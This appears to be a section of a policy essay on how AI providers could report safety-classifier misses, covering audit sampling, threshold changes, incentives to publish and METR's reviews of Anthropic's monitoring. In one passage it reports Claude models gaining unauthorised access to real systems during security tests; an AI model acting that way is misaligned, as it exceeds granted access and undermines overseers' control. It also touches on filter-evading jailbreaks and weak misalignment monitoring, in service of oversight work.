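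For most near misses, a simpler label would be enough. Anthropic's cyber classifiers distinguish between prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses (such as writing exploits), low-risk dual uses and benign uses. Fable 5's filter is meant to block the first two. If reviewers assigned each near miss to one of these categories, the provider could report how many exchanges it allowed but had meant to block, without counting harmless questions as failures.

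### What a useful report would contain

The entries below use the illustrative provider's audit and threshold change from earlier sections, with invented deployer settings.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Missed harm per million exchanges, scores of 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 400 (95% interval 290 to 510) |
| Missed harm per million exchanges, scores of 0.1 to just under 0.5 | 450 (165 to 970) |
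| Missed harm per million exchanges, scores below 0.1 | None found; 95% upper limit 2,850 |
| Sampling | 400, 600 and 1,000 exchanges drawn at random from the three bands |
| Threshold change | Raised from 0.8 to 0.9 after complaints; false positives fell from 300 to 50 a day and misses rose from 850 to 1,200 |
| Deployers' filters, by share of traffic | 70% at the default, 20% looser, 10% off |

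The sampling entry should also name any traffic the audit couldn't reach, such as requests from customers with zero data retention. It should give the reviewers' error rates too, so that readers can judge how many of the harmful labels may be mistakes.

The threshold entry should give the reason for the change and its effect on both false positives and false negatives. Each time Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters, it gave a figure for only one of the two.

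Deployer settings show how many people the provider's headline figure describes. Suppose the default filter misses 850 harmful exchanges per million, the looser one misses 1,200, and with no filter all 1,550 get through. If all three groups have similar traffic, the average is

0.7 × 850 + 0.2 × 1,200 + 0.1 × 1,550 = 990

which is 16% higher than the default filter's figure. The provider should report these settings only in aggregate, because a list of deployers without filters would tell attackers where to go.

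The report should also state how confirmed misses were discovered. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If outsiders find most of a provider's severe misses, its own monitoring probably has a gap.

### Arguments against publishing

Detailed reports could help attackers. Even without the wording that gets past a filter, miss rates broken down by language and type of harm could show them where to start. Attackers can also learn this by testing the filter themselves, though failed attempts can get their accounts banned. Governments and customers mostly can't run such tests, so secrecy leaves the public less informed than a determined attacker. A reasonable compromise is to publish the overall rates and give the breakdown to a regulator or an outside reviewer. The provider can withhold the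 wording of a jailbreak until it has a fix.

A more serious problem with raw counts is that companies look better if they don't search for misses. If one provider reviews only the exchanges it blocked and another runs the illustrative audit, the first will report no confirmed misses and the second will report 46 from a single day.

Anthropic had a similar experience, though with its models' behaviour rather than its filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In August, while preparing material requested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff came across a set of transcripts the scan had missed and found a fourth case, which might otherwise not have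 become public. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no other case as severe.

Regulators can reverse this incentive by judging providers on the upper limit of missed harm instead of the number of misses found. A provider that reviews ten times as many exchanges and still finds no harm can claim a limit about a tenth as high. A provider that reviews no allowed traffic can't claim any useful limit. This rewards providers for labelling more exchanges, but also for labelling them leniently, so someone outside the company has to check a sample of the labels.

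Lawyers may object that an audit creates evidence against the company. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs rely partly on what OpenAI's own reviewers allegedly concluded about the attacker's account. A written estimate of 850 harmful exchanges a day could be just as useful to a plaintiff, and a provider that fears this may decide not to make one. Aviation regulators, who faced a similar problem, waive penalties for many inadvertent violations that pilots report promptly.

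An AI regulator could likewise promise not to fine a provider for misses that it finds and reports itself. The comparison is limited because a provider chooses its threshold, whereas a pilot misreads a clearance by mistake. The promise shouldn't cover a provider that learns its filter is failing and doesn't fix it. It also wouldn't stop private lawsuits, which only legislation or the courts could limit. But a provider that never audited its filter may have to explain that in court too.

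Finally, two providers' classifiers may give the same exchange different scores, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Reports can avoid this problem by defining bands by rank. The illustrative near-miss band contains the exchanges in the riskiest 0.5% of traffic but not the riskiest 0.1%, which any provider can find in its own logs. Providers still differ in what they count as harmful and in their traffic, since a coding assistant and a companion chatbot attract different requests. An independent body could make providers easier to compare by keeping a private set of labelled exchanges and measuring how many each provider's filter blocks at its live threshold. Until then, readers can learn more by comparing a provider's report with its earlier ones than with its competitors'.

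### What METR saw in the withheld examples

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

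The internal version contained monitoring examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in the report was accurate. This monitoring covers Anthropic's own use of its models, but a report on classifier misses could mislead in the same way if it gave a miss rate and left out the worst exchanges.

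METR's position was weaker than that of a fully independent auditor. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither.

Redaction was heavier in a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

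A reviewer of safety classifiers should have at least that right, and should also be able to relabel part of the audit sample and publish the result. Suppose an outside reviewer rereads a random 100 of the 360 near misses that the illustrative provider's reviewers called harmless, and judges five harmful. The 360 represent 3,600 exchanges a day, so about 180 more of those would be harmful, and the estimate of harmful exchanges in the near-miss band would rise from 400 to 580 a day. Because the reviewer reread only 100 exchanges, the increase could be from about 60 to 410. The reviewer could publish these figures without quoting any exchanges.

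### OpenAI's Community Safety Report

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence and other safety issues, with anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't said which figures it will include. For example, it hasn't promised to publish the number of account bans or automatically ended chats, or to break down police referrals by country.

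Those figures would help readers follow cases from an automated flag to a review, a ban or a referral. But they cover only conversations that OpenAI's systems flagged, so the report would also need results from a random sample of unflagged ones.

A rise in referrals would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from more violence, better detection or looser criteria.
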